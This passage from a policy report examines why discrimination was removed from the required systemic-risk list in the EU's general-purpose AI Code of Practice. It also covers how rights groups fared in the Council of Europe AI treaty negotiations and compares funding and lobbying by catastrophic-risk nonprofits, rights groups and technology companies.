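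A company that chose to assess an optional risk had to write at least one scenario and set criteria for an acceptable risk, but it did not have to define measurable tiers. The draft still listed bias as a possible source of other systemic risks, so a company might have examined bias as a contributor to manipulation without assessing discrimination in its own right.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues applied the draft to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1's reported training compute fell below the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but the AI Office could still designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its reach. If DeepSeek then signed the Code, they argued, it could choose to do little about privacy and nothing about harmful bias or disinformation. That slightly overstates DeepSeek's freedom, since the conditional duty would still apply, but it fairly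 describes what a reluctant company could get away with.

### What makes a risk "systemic"?

The legal dispute was about Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the models.

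The drafters gave most weight to whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. In notes on the third draft, they explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on such risks. On this reading, detailed help with a biological weapon qualifies because only very capable models can give it, while biased advice about job applicants does not.

Critics answered that the definition mentions fundamental rights by name. They also cited Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy among the risks these models can pose. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators took this recital almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, which also covers discrimination and privacy. Caroli, one of the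 critics, knew the Act well because she had worked on it in the European Parliament.

The European arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT Europe) objected that the drafters had added a second test. A model already had to be powerful enough to come under the systemic-risk rules, and now each risk also had to arise from the features that made the model powerful. CDT Europe thought that the scale of use should count as well, because one biased model can affect thousands of products. It pointed out that the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications if technical standards neglect fundamental rights. CDT Europe argued that it would be odd to accept the same neglect in the Code.

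CDT Europe also disputed the assumption that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research finding that larger models can process African-American English better and yet produce output more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern is general, at least some discrimination grows with capability, though one study of one dialect cannot show that all discrimination does.

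On 25 March 2025, eight negotiators of the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. The others were current and former members of the Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens. The eight argued that the drafters had confused the test for designating a model with the list of risks its provider must then assess. They said that once the EU designated a model, whether for its capabilities or its reach, the provider had to assess every kind of systemic risk in the Act's definition. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

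A few days later a group of drafting participants, mostly rights organisations, sent Virkkunen their own letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. They endorsed the negotiators' reading and objected that, under the third draft, a company would select risks rather than investigate them. Outside assessors would examine only the selected risks, and firms building products on the company's model might not be told about the others.

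Neither side's reading is fully convincing. The negotiators had to explain away the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which appear in the definition of the risk and not only in the test for designating a model. Legislators' statements after a law has passed about what they meant are also weaker evidence than the text. But on the drafters' reading, the words "fundamental rights" have very little effect.

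The European Commission's second draft lists the considerations the drafters used to choose the required risks. The first consideration is that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the resulting list included discrimination. The AI Act did not change between December and March, so the legal definition alone cannot explain why the drafters later removed discrimination.

### Would other laws have covered the gap?

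The drafters' second reason was that the risks they had moved, though serious, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The Center for Democracy & Technology went through those laws one by one and found gaps in each.

| Law | Gap according to CDT Europe |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules for finished AI systems | A product can contain a very powerful model and still fall outside the high-risk category. The maker of a high-risk product must deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. |
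| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Whether it applies to a model depends on a case-by-case judgement about whether the model contains personal data. |
| Digital Services Act | Its duty to assess risks to rights covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
| Digital Markets Act | It applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. |

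The drafters' argument is strongest for products like the hiring tool, because the AI Act already treats recruitment systems as high-risk and requires the firm selling the tool to check its data and manage its risks. But that firm may be unable to remove bias that comes from the underlying model. The third draft did little to help, since it required model providers to document how they looked for bias but not to share this with the firms that bought their models.

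The joint letter, which appeared again in April as 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), added that one company's duty does not cancel another's. The Act expects model providers to deal with systemic risks even when product makers must deal with the same risks later. The letter also answered the claim that rights risks are visible only in finished products, citing a list of hazards from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that developers can look for such problems in the model itself.

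### Did catastrophic-risk nonprofits ask for the change?

The Future Society, a catastrophic-risk nonprofit, signed the CDT letter with ARTICLE 19, 5Rights Foundation and CDT Europe, asking the Commission to put fundamental rights and the sexual abuse of children back among the systemic risks. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that catastrophic-risk nonprofits caused the demotion. If they had, they would probably have argued for a shorter list, or at least kept quiet when rights groups protested.

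The Ada Lovelace Institute and Pour Demain, which have ties to both camps, also signed. CAIDP, which took part in three of the four working groups, separately objected that the draft had made assessing rights risks "optional".

This evidence is limited, because The Future Society works on a broader range of issues than most catastrophic-risk nonprofits, and its signature does not show what the Future of Life Institute or CeSIA wanted. The AI Office does not appear to have published the written comments on the drafts, so outsiders cannot check them all. A nonprofit worried about extinction might also have had reason to want a short list of risks, so that companies and regulators could concentrate on the worst outcomes. Still, there seems to be no public record of a catastrophic-risk nonprofit asking the drafters to remove discrimination from the list.

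The edits do not look like a trade either. When the drafters removed the discrimination risk, they did not add a new catastrophic one. They changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders had found the original label clearer. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits commonly use "loss of control" and may have been among those stakeholders, but rights groups lost nothing from the change of label.

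Indirect influence is more plausible. According to the joint letter, the chairs defended the third draft by saying it would make compliance easy because it followed safety frameworks that many companies were "already using". The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination.

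The European Commission's third draft also refers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made at the Seoul summit. The summits' early focus on catastrophe may therefore have reached the Code through company policies. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits had promoted that focus, but companies wrote the policies, and the drafters chose to model the Code on them.

### What did companies ask for?

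Google and Microsoft asked for checks for discrimination to be made optional, which is almost exactly what happened. Their requests, in papers that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained, are identically worded, which suggests that the companies coordinated or worked from a common text. The requests almost certainly came before the third draft, because they make sense only as comments on a draft in which the checks were compulsory.

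This fits the edit much better than anything known about nonprofits, but companies could have asked for a change that the drafters had already decided to make. The chairs received 336 written submissions on the second draft, according to the European Commission's opening statement to the third. In their notes, they attributed the narrower use of risk tiers to "stakeholder feedback", and they did not identify whose comments had persuaded them.

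Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues nevertheless blamed corporate pressure. They reported that someone at a March workshop for civil society had described a need to reduce the demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules prevented them from naming the speaker. The joint letter's signatories likewise feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure" to shrink the Code to get more companies to sign it.

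Industry did not get everything it wanted. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the required list as well. It argued that manipulation depends on how a company builds a model into a product, and that the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. The drafters had accepted very similar arguments about discrimination, but this time they refused, and manipulation is still one of the four required risks.

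That refusal suggests that lobbying alone was not enough, and it makes the drafters' reasoning harder to defend. If coverage by another law was a good reason to remove the risk of discrimination, it should also have counted against including manipulation. The drafters might answer that persuading large numbers of people in long, tailored conversations depends more on advanced capabilities than discrimination does. That distinction is reasonable, but it rests on the definition in Article 3(65), not on the existence of other laws.

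Companies also disagreed about the list. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected to the four required risks themselves and wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead. On that point it was closer to the rights groups than to the frontier-safety specialists.

### The drafters' expertise and the AI Office's advice

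Most of the chairs and vice-chairs for systemic risk came from frontier AI safety, and this probably affected which risks looked easiest to assess. In the European Commission's second draft, they defined a state-of-the-art test as one that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept as among the best. That standard suits tests for hacking or weapons knowledge better than tests for discrimination, where lawyers and people who have studied hiring or welfare decisions may know more about what to measure.

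Yet the same people had twice put discrimination on the required list. Their expertise may explain why the four remaining risks seemed safe choices once they wanted a shorter list, but not why they wanted one in March when they had not in December.

The AI Office may have contributed to this. It gave the chairs legal advice, and it said in a note in the second draft that "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign the Code. It also suggested that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines. This shows that the AI Office was already worried about how far the Code could go in interpreting the Act, though the note contained no proposal to remove discrimination from the list.

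Company lobbying is the best-supported explanation for the timing, because two major providers made the same specific request shortly before the drafters granted it. The legal reading gave the drafters a respectable reason to agree, and their experience in frontier safety made the remaining list look complete to them. No document made public so far shows which of these was decisive. The evidence that catastrophic-risk nonprofits caused the change is much weaker, since the only one with a known position on the third draft's list opposed it.

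### What does the final Code require on fundamental rights?

The final Code is stronger than the third draft but does not restore discrimination to the required list. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks and must also identify others, including risks to fundamental rights.

1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It must base the list on five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression are among the examples it "will draw upon".
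2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list, using information about its own model, similar models and past incidents.
3. It decides which of them are systemic, using the three-part definition in Article 3(65).
4. It analyses each systemic risk in full, estimates its probability and severity, and sets criteria for what is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has reduced it.
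5. It describes this process and the results in a report to the AI Office.

The maker of the hiring model must therefore consider discrimination, but it does not have to conclude that the risk is systemic. It can still use the third draft's most important way out of the full assessment, which is to argue at step 3 that weaker models discriminate too. Even then, its report must describe how it identified risks of this type, so the AI Office can question the decision.

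The public may never see that reasoning, because a company must publish summaries of its reports only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may also remove commercially sensitive information from them.

Even if the company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, the rules are looser than for the four required risks. The company must always set measurable tiers for those four, based on what the model can do, but it may use other criteria for discrimination if tiers are unsuitable. That flexibility is sensible, since the harm from a biased model may depend more on who uses it than on how capable it is, but it also makes companies harder to compare.

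The final text strengthens rights protections in three other places. The drafters added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk, which the AI Office can cite against a company that sees no link between rights and capabilities. They also restored a reference to democratic processes in the entry on manipulation. And a signatory that learns its model led to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights must normally report it within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

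This partly met the demands that rights groups had made in March. The signatories of the joint letter had wanted companies to be required to investigate risks to rights, and the first two steps largely provide for that. They had also asked for these risks to be listed among the types of systemic risk. Rights are now one of the five types, but the list is only a starting point for the company's own decision. CDT Europe had wanted companies to set unacceptable levels of harm to rights in advance and had objected to the test based on high-impact capabilities. Companies still do not have to set those levels, and the test remains.

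Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company has met its duties under the Act. In principle, the Commission could accept that a signatory had followed all five steps and still find that it had misread Article 3(65).

The Commission can now fine providers, but there seems to be no public decision yet on whether a company may dismiss discrimination because weaker models discriminate too. The July 2026 amendment on the Code's general validity did not change the Code's risk list. Another change to the Act banned AI apps that produce fake nude images, one of the harms in the lower tier. In the third draft, the chairs recommended reviewing the safety and security section at least every two years. On that timetable, rights groups could next ask for discrimination to return to the required list in the summer of 2027.

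## Did rights groups fare better in a treaty founded on human rights?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a useful comparison with the summits and the Code because its framing suited rights groups from the start. Its full title refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, its principles include equality and privacy, and it was never organised around catastrophic risk. If competition from catastrophic-risk nonprofits was what held rights groups back elsewhere, they should have done well in these negotiations. They won some useful provisions, but governments wrote the text without them and left large gaps in what it covers.

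### Who could attend the negotiations?

Only member states could vote on the drafting committee. Others who could attend included the EU, governments such as the United States, Canada and Japan, international organisations, technology companies with a Council of Europe partnership, and observers from civil society, universities and business, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. New observers needed the consent of every member state, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations. In September 2022 the governments admitted two rights groups, Fair Trials and 5Rights Foundation.

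Rights groups held many of the observer places. For the final session in March 2024, the Council of Europe (2024) listed 31 organisations from civil society, academia and other parts of the private sector, and 20 of them sent someone. AlgorithmWatch, 5Rights, Global Partners Digital and the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis attended, and CAIDP sent six people. Access Now and Human Rights Watch had places but did not attend that session.

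The Future Society was the only clear catastrophic-risk nonprofit on the list. It had been an observer since the preparatory committee of 2019 to 2021, but it sent nobody to the final session. It was also absent in January 2024, according to the Council of Europe's (2024) attendance list for that meeting, and it does not appear on the list for September 2022. It may have attended other sessions or commented in writing. The Future of Life Institute is on none of the three lists. Pour Demain, which has ties to both camps, and the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, attended in 2024. Even if both counted as catastrophic-risk nonprofits, that camp would have had only three of the 31 places.

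### A drafting group for governments only

During the preparatory stage, observers could speak, send in comments and join working groups. Some rights groups doubted this would last. In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, issued the day after the preparatory committee's last session, four of them asked the Council of Europe to keep the treaty negotiations open to civil society.

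The change came in September 2022, when the United States proposed that only states that might join the treaty should draft it. Canada and Britain spoke in support, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation with observer status. The ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that the committee never formally approved the proposal, but that the minutes presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a report by the news site Euractiv that makes the same allegation. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the United States had pressured the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty.

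The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), dated the last day of the meeting, records that the committee set up a drafting group of "potential Parties" and mentions no irregularity.

Whatever happened in September, governments had a chance to reverse it. Observers wrote to the committee's bureau, its steering body, on 4 January 2023. The bureau met the next day and recommended keeping the drafting group closed, while promising all stakeholders "continued meaningful participation", according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2023). At the full committee meeting a week later, Slovenia, Austria and other states spoke in favour of using outside expertise. Britain and the EU then suggested upholding the decision, and the other delegations agreed. The United States had made the proposal but had no vote, and the member states that did have votes chose to keep the group closed.

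Governments gave several reasons for working in a closed group. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that some delegations wanted a smaller format and preferred to describe the draft publicly only after agreeing on its main elements. Officials told Hoxtell that a closed group would work faster and that leaks had made it harder for states to speak frankly. Euractiv reported that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. These reasons are compatible, and none involves favoring one kind of nonprofit over another.

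Observers could still attend the full committee and comment on drafts in writing, but they often had little time to comment. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so networks could not consult their own members about them. Some civil society organisations repeated their written comments aloud at the full committee's meetings to make sure delegates noticed them.

Three members of CAIDP protested in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). They blamed "non-Member States" and the European Commission, which had told its delegates to slow the talks until the AI Act was further along. They also thought the Council of Europe should not have followed the precedent of its cybercrime convention, which it had negotiated with police cooperation in mind. They preferred the precedent of its updated data-protection convention, which civil society had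 helped to shape.

Business observers also lost access to the drafting, unlike the providers who had private workshops with the Code's chairs. Meta sent five people to the September 2022 meeting, more than any civil society organisation, but Meta, Microsoft and Google sent no one to the last meeting. Hoxtell found that companies lost interest because they realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of influence here.

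### Should the treaty cover private companies?

Rights groups wanted companies to have the same obligations as public bodies. In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), seven observer organisations asked for a treaty that covered the public and private sectors "without blanket exemptions". ARTICLE 19's open letter, *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, had many more signatories and called on negotiators to cover the two sectors equally. Karine Caunes of CAIDP argued that most of the risks to human rights and democracy came from how companies design and use AI.

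The negotiating states considered two models. Under the opt-out model, which the European Commission favoured, the treaty would apply to companies unless a state exempted itself. Under the opt-in model, it would apply only to public authorities, and to companies working for them, unless a state chose to extend it. The United States insisted on the opt-in model. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration's executive order applied mainly to federal agencies, so American officials did not want to promise more than they could deliver.

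By January 2024 the talks had stalled. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Four of the five had no vote, but CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* points out that the treaty would have much less reach without their signatures. Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, also preferred wide membership to stricter rules. They had little to lose, because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU anyway.

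Companies probably welcomed the American position, and some argued for it. *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), published by SIIA, a US software trade association, warned that "binding requirements for America's private sector" could clash with White House policy. It also cited the voluntary promises leading AI companies had already made. In *Battle in Strasbourg*, AlgorithmWatch's Müller blamed both "narrow state interest and companies' lobbying". The legal limits on the administration are enough to explain its position without the lobbying, though the two may have reinforced each other.

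The final wording of Article 3(1)(b) is a compromise that leans towards the American side. If a police force uses facial recognition, the treaty's obligations apply in full to the police and to any company operating the system on their behalf. If a supermarket uses the same software to watch its customers, the state must still address the risks, but it can choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors and taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it will do.

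The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. Hoxtell describes the outcome as a win for the opt-in model. That is a fair account of the bargaining, but the clause is not a complete exemption, because a government cannot declare that it will ignore risks from companies, though it can choose weak measures and call them appropriate.

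In April 2024, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly objected that the draft treaty did not cover public and private actors equally. It asked member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when ratifying it.

### National security

The United States and the EU swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly to make joining harder for governments that abuse human rights in the name of security. The European Commission refused because EU governments had not authorised it to negotiate on national security and had insisted on a similar exclusion in the AI Act.

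Rights groups agreed with the Americans on this point. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), a group of them opposed any blanket exemption for national security or defence. They probably could not have won on defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts it outside the organisation's mandate.

The final treaty does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must be consistent with international law, including human-rights law. Civil society helped secure that condition, though it mostly restates duties that governments already have.

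Rights groups lost both disputes despite having a powerful ally in each. The United States backed them on security but opposed them on companies, and the Commission did the reverse. The two then each gave way on the issue where the other was least willing to compromise.

### What else did rights groups get?

The January 2023 statement also contained demands on which the negotiators went at least part of the way.

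| Demand | Final treaty |
|---|---|
| Prohibit systems with unacceptable risks, such as discriminatory biometrics and mass surveillance | Names no prohibited use; each party considers whether a use needs a ban or moratorium |
| Compulsory, public impact assessments for public bodies | Requires assessments of risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves the method to each party |
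| Effective redress | Requires remedies and a way to challenge decisions when AI significantly affects someone's human rights |
| Independent oversight, nationally and at the Council of Europe | Requires national oversight bodies and creates a conference of the parties |

Hoxtell counts the assessments as a win for civil society, and an official told him that civil society's arguments had influenced both the treaty and its explanatory report. The text on prohibitions became weaker, however. The first draft had suggested definitions of practices that states might prohibit, including some kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring.

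Public bodies with a legal mandate to protect rights were also unhappy when the drafting ended. When the committee approved the text, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions stated its concern about both the contents and the way the committee had examined them. CAIDP joined the statement and Equinet joined part of it, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024). Equinet (2024), which represents 48 national equality authorities from 38 European states, published its own critical observations the day after the session ended.

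### Were catastrophic-risk nonprofits a necessary cause?

The treaty shows that rights groups can be excluded and a text weakened even where catastrophic-risk nonprofits are marginal. Governments closed the drafting group to every observer, and a disagreement between the United States and the EU narrowed the treaty's scope. So when rights groups lose access or a text exempts companies, it is not safe to assume that catastrophic-risk nonprofits were responsible.

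Catastrophic-risk nonprofits may still have helped crowd out rights groups elsewhere. Governments can exclude rights groups on their own in one negotiation and still follow a nonprofit's advice about whom to invite to another. The treaty refutes only the claim that these nonprofits are the only possible cause of exclusion, and few critics claim that.

The treaty is also an unusual case. Governments first closed the drafting group two months before the release of ChatGPT and more than a year before the Bletchley summit, when catastrophic risk had much less political attention. The committee's mandate had already settled the treaty's subject, and catastrophic-risk nonprofits may have stayed away because they saw little chance of changing it. If so, their absence is weak evidence of how they behave when an agenda is still open. And because the drafting group had no places for civil society,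 the treaty provides no evidence on whether one nonprofit displaces another when a host has a few places to give out.

### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, 15 of them Council of Europe member states, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. Until the treaty enters into force, it does not oblige any signatory, including the EU, to carry out its provisions.

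All five governments that had threatened to stay out over private companies have signed the treaty, but none has ratified it. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under the Trump administration. European governments may therefore have weakened the treaty for a country that will never be bound by it.

Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet to oversee how they carry it out and will decide how much access civil society has to those meetings. A new Council of Europe committee on digital technologies has taken over from the one that drafted the treaty. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, reported in May that it was joining the new committee's group of 34 civil society observers, which includes AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch and The Future Society.

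## Does work on catastrophic risk take money and attention from present harms?

The Council of Europe talks provide little evidence on whether donors, officials and researchers are gradually turning towards catastrophic risk and leaving less money and attention for present harms. Work on catastrophic risk attracts far more philanthropic money than rights groups in Europe do. But there is little sign that donors took the money from rights groups, and the largest experiments on the subject found no consistent drop in public concern about present harms. There is much less evidence on officials' time.

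### Why $336 million and €1.8 million are not comparable

In a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues complain that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". Their main figure is the $336 million they say Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. The same sentence describes OpenAI's grants "since 2023", so a reader could easily mistake the $336 million for recent spending. Their source, the LessWrong forum post *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, gives it as the foundation's total since 2017. In 2023 Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety.

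For rights groups, the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* announces two-year grant renewals. EDRi and CDT Europe each get €120,000, or €60,000 a year. The Fund chose the 14 from 24 existing grantees and ended its support for the other ten.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from comparing different things. The first covers about seven years and the second covers two. The €1.8 million also counts only one round of renewals, not the Fund's other grants. The European AI & Society Fund awarded €3.5 million in 2024, according to its *Our impact in 2024*, while the LessWrong overview estimates Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year at $63.6 million. The ratios below treat a euro as worth a dollar, which is close enough for this purpose.

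| Comparison | Open Philanthropy | European AI & Society Fund | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | $336 million since 2017 | €1.8 million over two years | 187 to 1 |
| Average per year | $48 million | €0.9 million | 53 to 1 |
| Grants made in 2024 | $63.6 million | €3.5 million | 18 to 1 |

A ratio of 18 to 1 is still large, but the two funders pay for different work in different places. The overview counts research on risks from advanced AI, wherever it happens, and deliberately leaves out fairness, privacy and disinformation. Typical recipients are research organisations such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. The Fund pays for campaigning, lawsuits and investigations in Europe. With its renewed grant, for example, Homo Digitalis will build a public register of the AI systems that Greek authorities use.

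Grants for technical research, such as studying the inside of a neural network, do not pay for lobbying. Some of Open Philanthropy's money has gone into policy, including the fellowships in Washington that Politico investigated, but the $336 million total does not separate policy from research. Very little of it went to the Future of Life Institute, the camp's best-known lobbying organisation in Brussels. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists four general-support grants, one a year from 2017 to 2020, of between $100,000 and $250,000 each. They add up to $626,000, less than 0.2% of the total. The institute has other money, including a cryptocurrency gift that a commenter on the LessWrong post put at $600 million, though the post's own estimate of the institute's AI safety grants in 2024 is only $5 million.

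Each camp also has other funders. The overview puts all AI safety funding in 2024 at $111.2 million, including grants from the US National Science Foundation and OpenAI. Rights groups draw on large American foundations. In October 2025, ten of these foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. If they spend it evenly, that is $100 million a year, close to the overview's figure for all AI safety funding. But the programme covers education and culture as well as rights, is not specifically for Europe, and may include money the foundations would have spent anyway.

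### Lobbying staff and budgets in Brussels

The number of people who lobby EU institutions is a better measure of influence over EU rules than research grants are. Lobbyists declare their staff and some of their spending in the EU Transparency Register, which the website LobbyFacts republishes. LobbyFacts' *European Digital Rights (EDRi)* shows that in 2020 EDRi declared the equivalent of 5.5 full-time lobbyists and costs of €300,000 to €399,999. LobbyFacts warns that EDRi may have over-declared both. For 2023, it lists The Future Society with four part-time lobbyists, equivalent to two full-time staff, and a total budget of just under €2 million.

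The budget figures are not comparable, because EDRi's covers only lobbying and The Future Society's covers everything the organisation does, including its work in the United States. Since September 2021 non-commercial organisations have not had to declare what they spend on lobbying. The staff figures are more comparable, although they are three years apart, and by that measure EDRi, the rights group, was the larger lobbyist. One organisation from each camp can't represent the whole field, and the Future of Life Institute's figures may be quite different. Still, these register entries don't support the idea that a big research budget for AI safety means a big lobbying team in Brussels.

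Technology companies lobby on a much larger scale than these nonprofits. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Euronews reported that the ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, an article on the same research, puts the industry's workforce at the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. EDRi and The Future Society had together declared the equivalent of 7.5 full-time lobbyists.

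Other figures for the industry's lobbying spending are lower, mostly because they cover fewer companies. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* counts only Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and gives a total of more than €35 million for 2025. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) reported €73 million for large technology companies in 2026. This does not show a fall from €151 million, because LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) includes only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year.

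All these figures are rough. Companies declare their spending in bands, and the two watchdogs used the bottom of the band for nearly every company, so the €151 million is probably too low. But some companies overstate their spending. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025) found at least 12 implausibly high entries among 175 that declared €1 million or more. The totals also cover lobbying on every digital law, not just the AI Act.

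Even a large error in these figures would not change their order. The Centre for Future Generations compared the industry's €151 million with the roughly €4 million that the European AI & Society Fund gave out in 2025, and pointed out that the industry spends more in a month than the Fund does in a year. Rights groups have good reason to feel outspent in Brussels, but companies account for nearly all of the difference. The companies also had separate meetings with the drafters of the Code.

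### Did donors move money from one cause to the other?

The best evidence comes from *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), a review that the European AI & Society Fund carried out soon after catastrophic risk became a major public issue. The Fund surveyed its grantees, interviewed people at 11 foundations and researched 32 other organisations. It raises money for rights groups and was openly critical of effective altruism. It described "a flood of Silicon Valley money" into the movement, which it thought had helped to drive the debate about extinction.

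Yet it did not report that this money had reduced anyone else's budget. It found "little interaction" between the new foundations built on technology fortunes and the older European ones that support rights groups. The largest donors to AI safety also made their fortunes in technology. Dustin Moskovitz, who made his money from Facebook and Asana, is Open Philanthropy's main funder, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn is the main funder of the second-largest source in the LessWrong overview. As far as the Fund's account shows, neither had previously been a major funder of European digital-rights work.

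Donor lists also suggest that the camps mostly raise money from different donors. In 2025 EDRi thanked 14 foundations and funds, including Ford, MacArthur, Luminate and the Open Society Foundations. None is among the five major contributors that The Future Society declared for 2023. DALHAP Investments gave the most of those five, €750,000, and the Future of Life Institute gave €365,000. The lists are from different years, and one of The Future Society's contributors, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, can pass on money from donors who are not named in the list.

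One possible point of competition is the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which gave The Future Society €155,000 in 2023 and was also among the organisations the Fund researched while looking for new supporters. It could plausibly finance either camp, but nothing in the register or the review suggests that it turned down a rights group to pay for work on catastrophic risk.

Grantees had other explanations for their money troubles. They relied heavily on three funders, the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, and several worried that some of their funders were rethinking their strategies. Many said that without further grants they would have to cut back their AI work sharply or stop it. Foundations were also dealing with the war in Ukraine, the climate emergency and inflation, and some feared that funding any AI work would take money from their existing priorities. Foundations that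 supported disabled people or migrants were therefore usually weighing grants on algorithmic discrimination against grants for other social causes.

Publicity about AI seems to have helped. The European AI & Society Fund found that the "media frenzy" after ChatGPT's release was making foundations more aware of how AI affected their own fields. Much of that coverage was about what chatbots could do, so talk of extinction was not the only cause. The Fund's income then grew, and its partner foundations increased from 14 in June 2023 to 17 by the end of 2024. The Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* later reported that it had raised €10 million in 18 months. In August 2026 DevelopmentAid's *Call for proposals* (2026) advertised a further €2 million programme from the Fund, to help groups influence how people think about AI.

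Both budgets grew, so money probably didn't simply move from one to the other. Rights groups might still have grown faster if catastrophic risk had been less prominent. Some technology fortunes do pay for rights work, and the Fund named Omidyar Network and Luminate as exceptions to the general pattern. Some AI safety donors might therefore have funded rights groups instead, though probably not most of them. It is more likely that AI safety drew new money, but proving this would require donors to say what else they had considered.

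The trend in the United States is less clear. A programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation told the Fund that American foundations had expanded their work on AI and society around 2017, and again after the racial-justice protests of 2020. By 2023 hardly any new funders were appearing, and interest in paying for work against bias was already declining. This timing fits the claim that catastrophic-risk work diverted money from present harms, but the Fund does not mention catastrophic risk as a cause in its account of the interview, and a fading response to the protests would explain the decline equally well.

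### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

The claim is also about attention. People might care less about biased software after hearing that AI could kill everyone. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people, that tested this.

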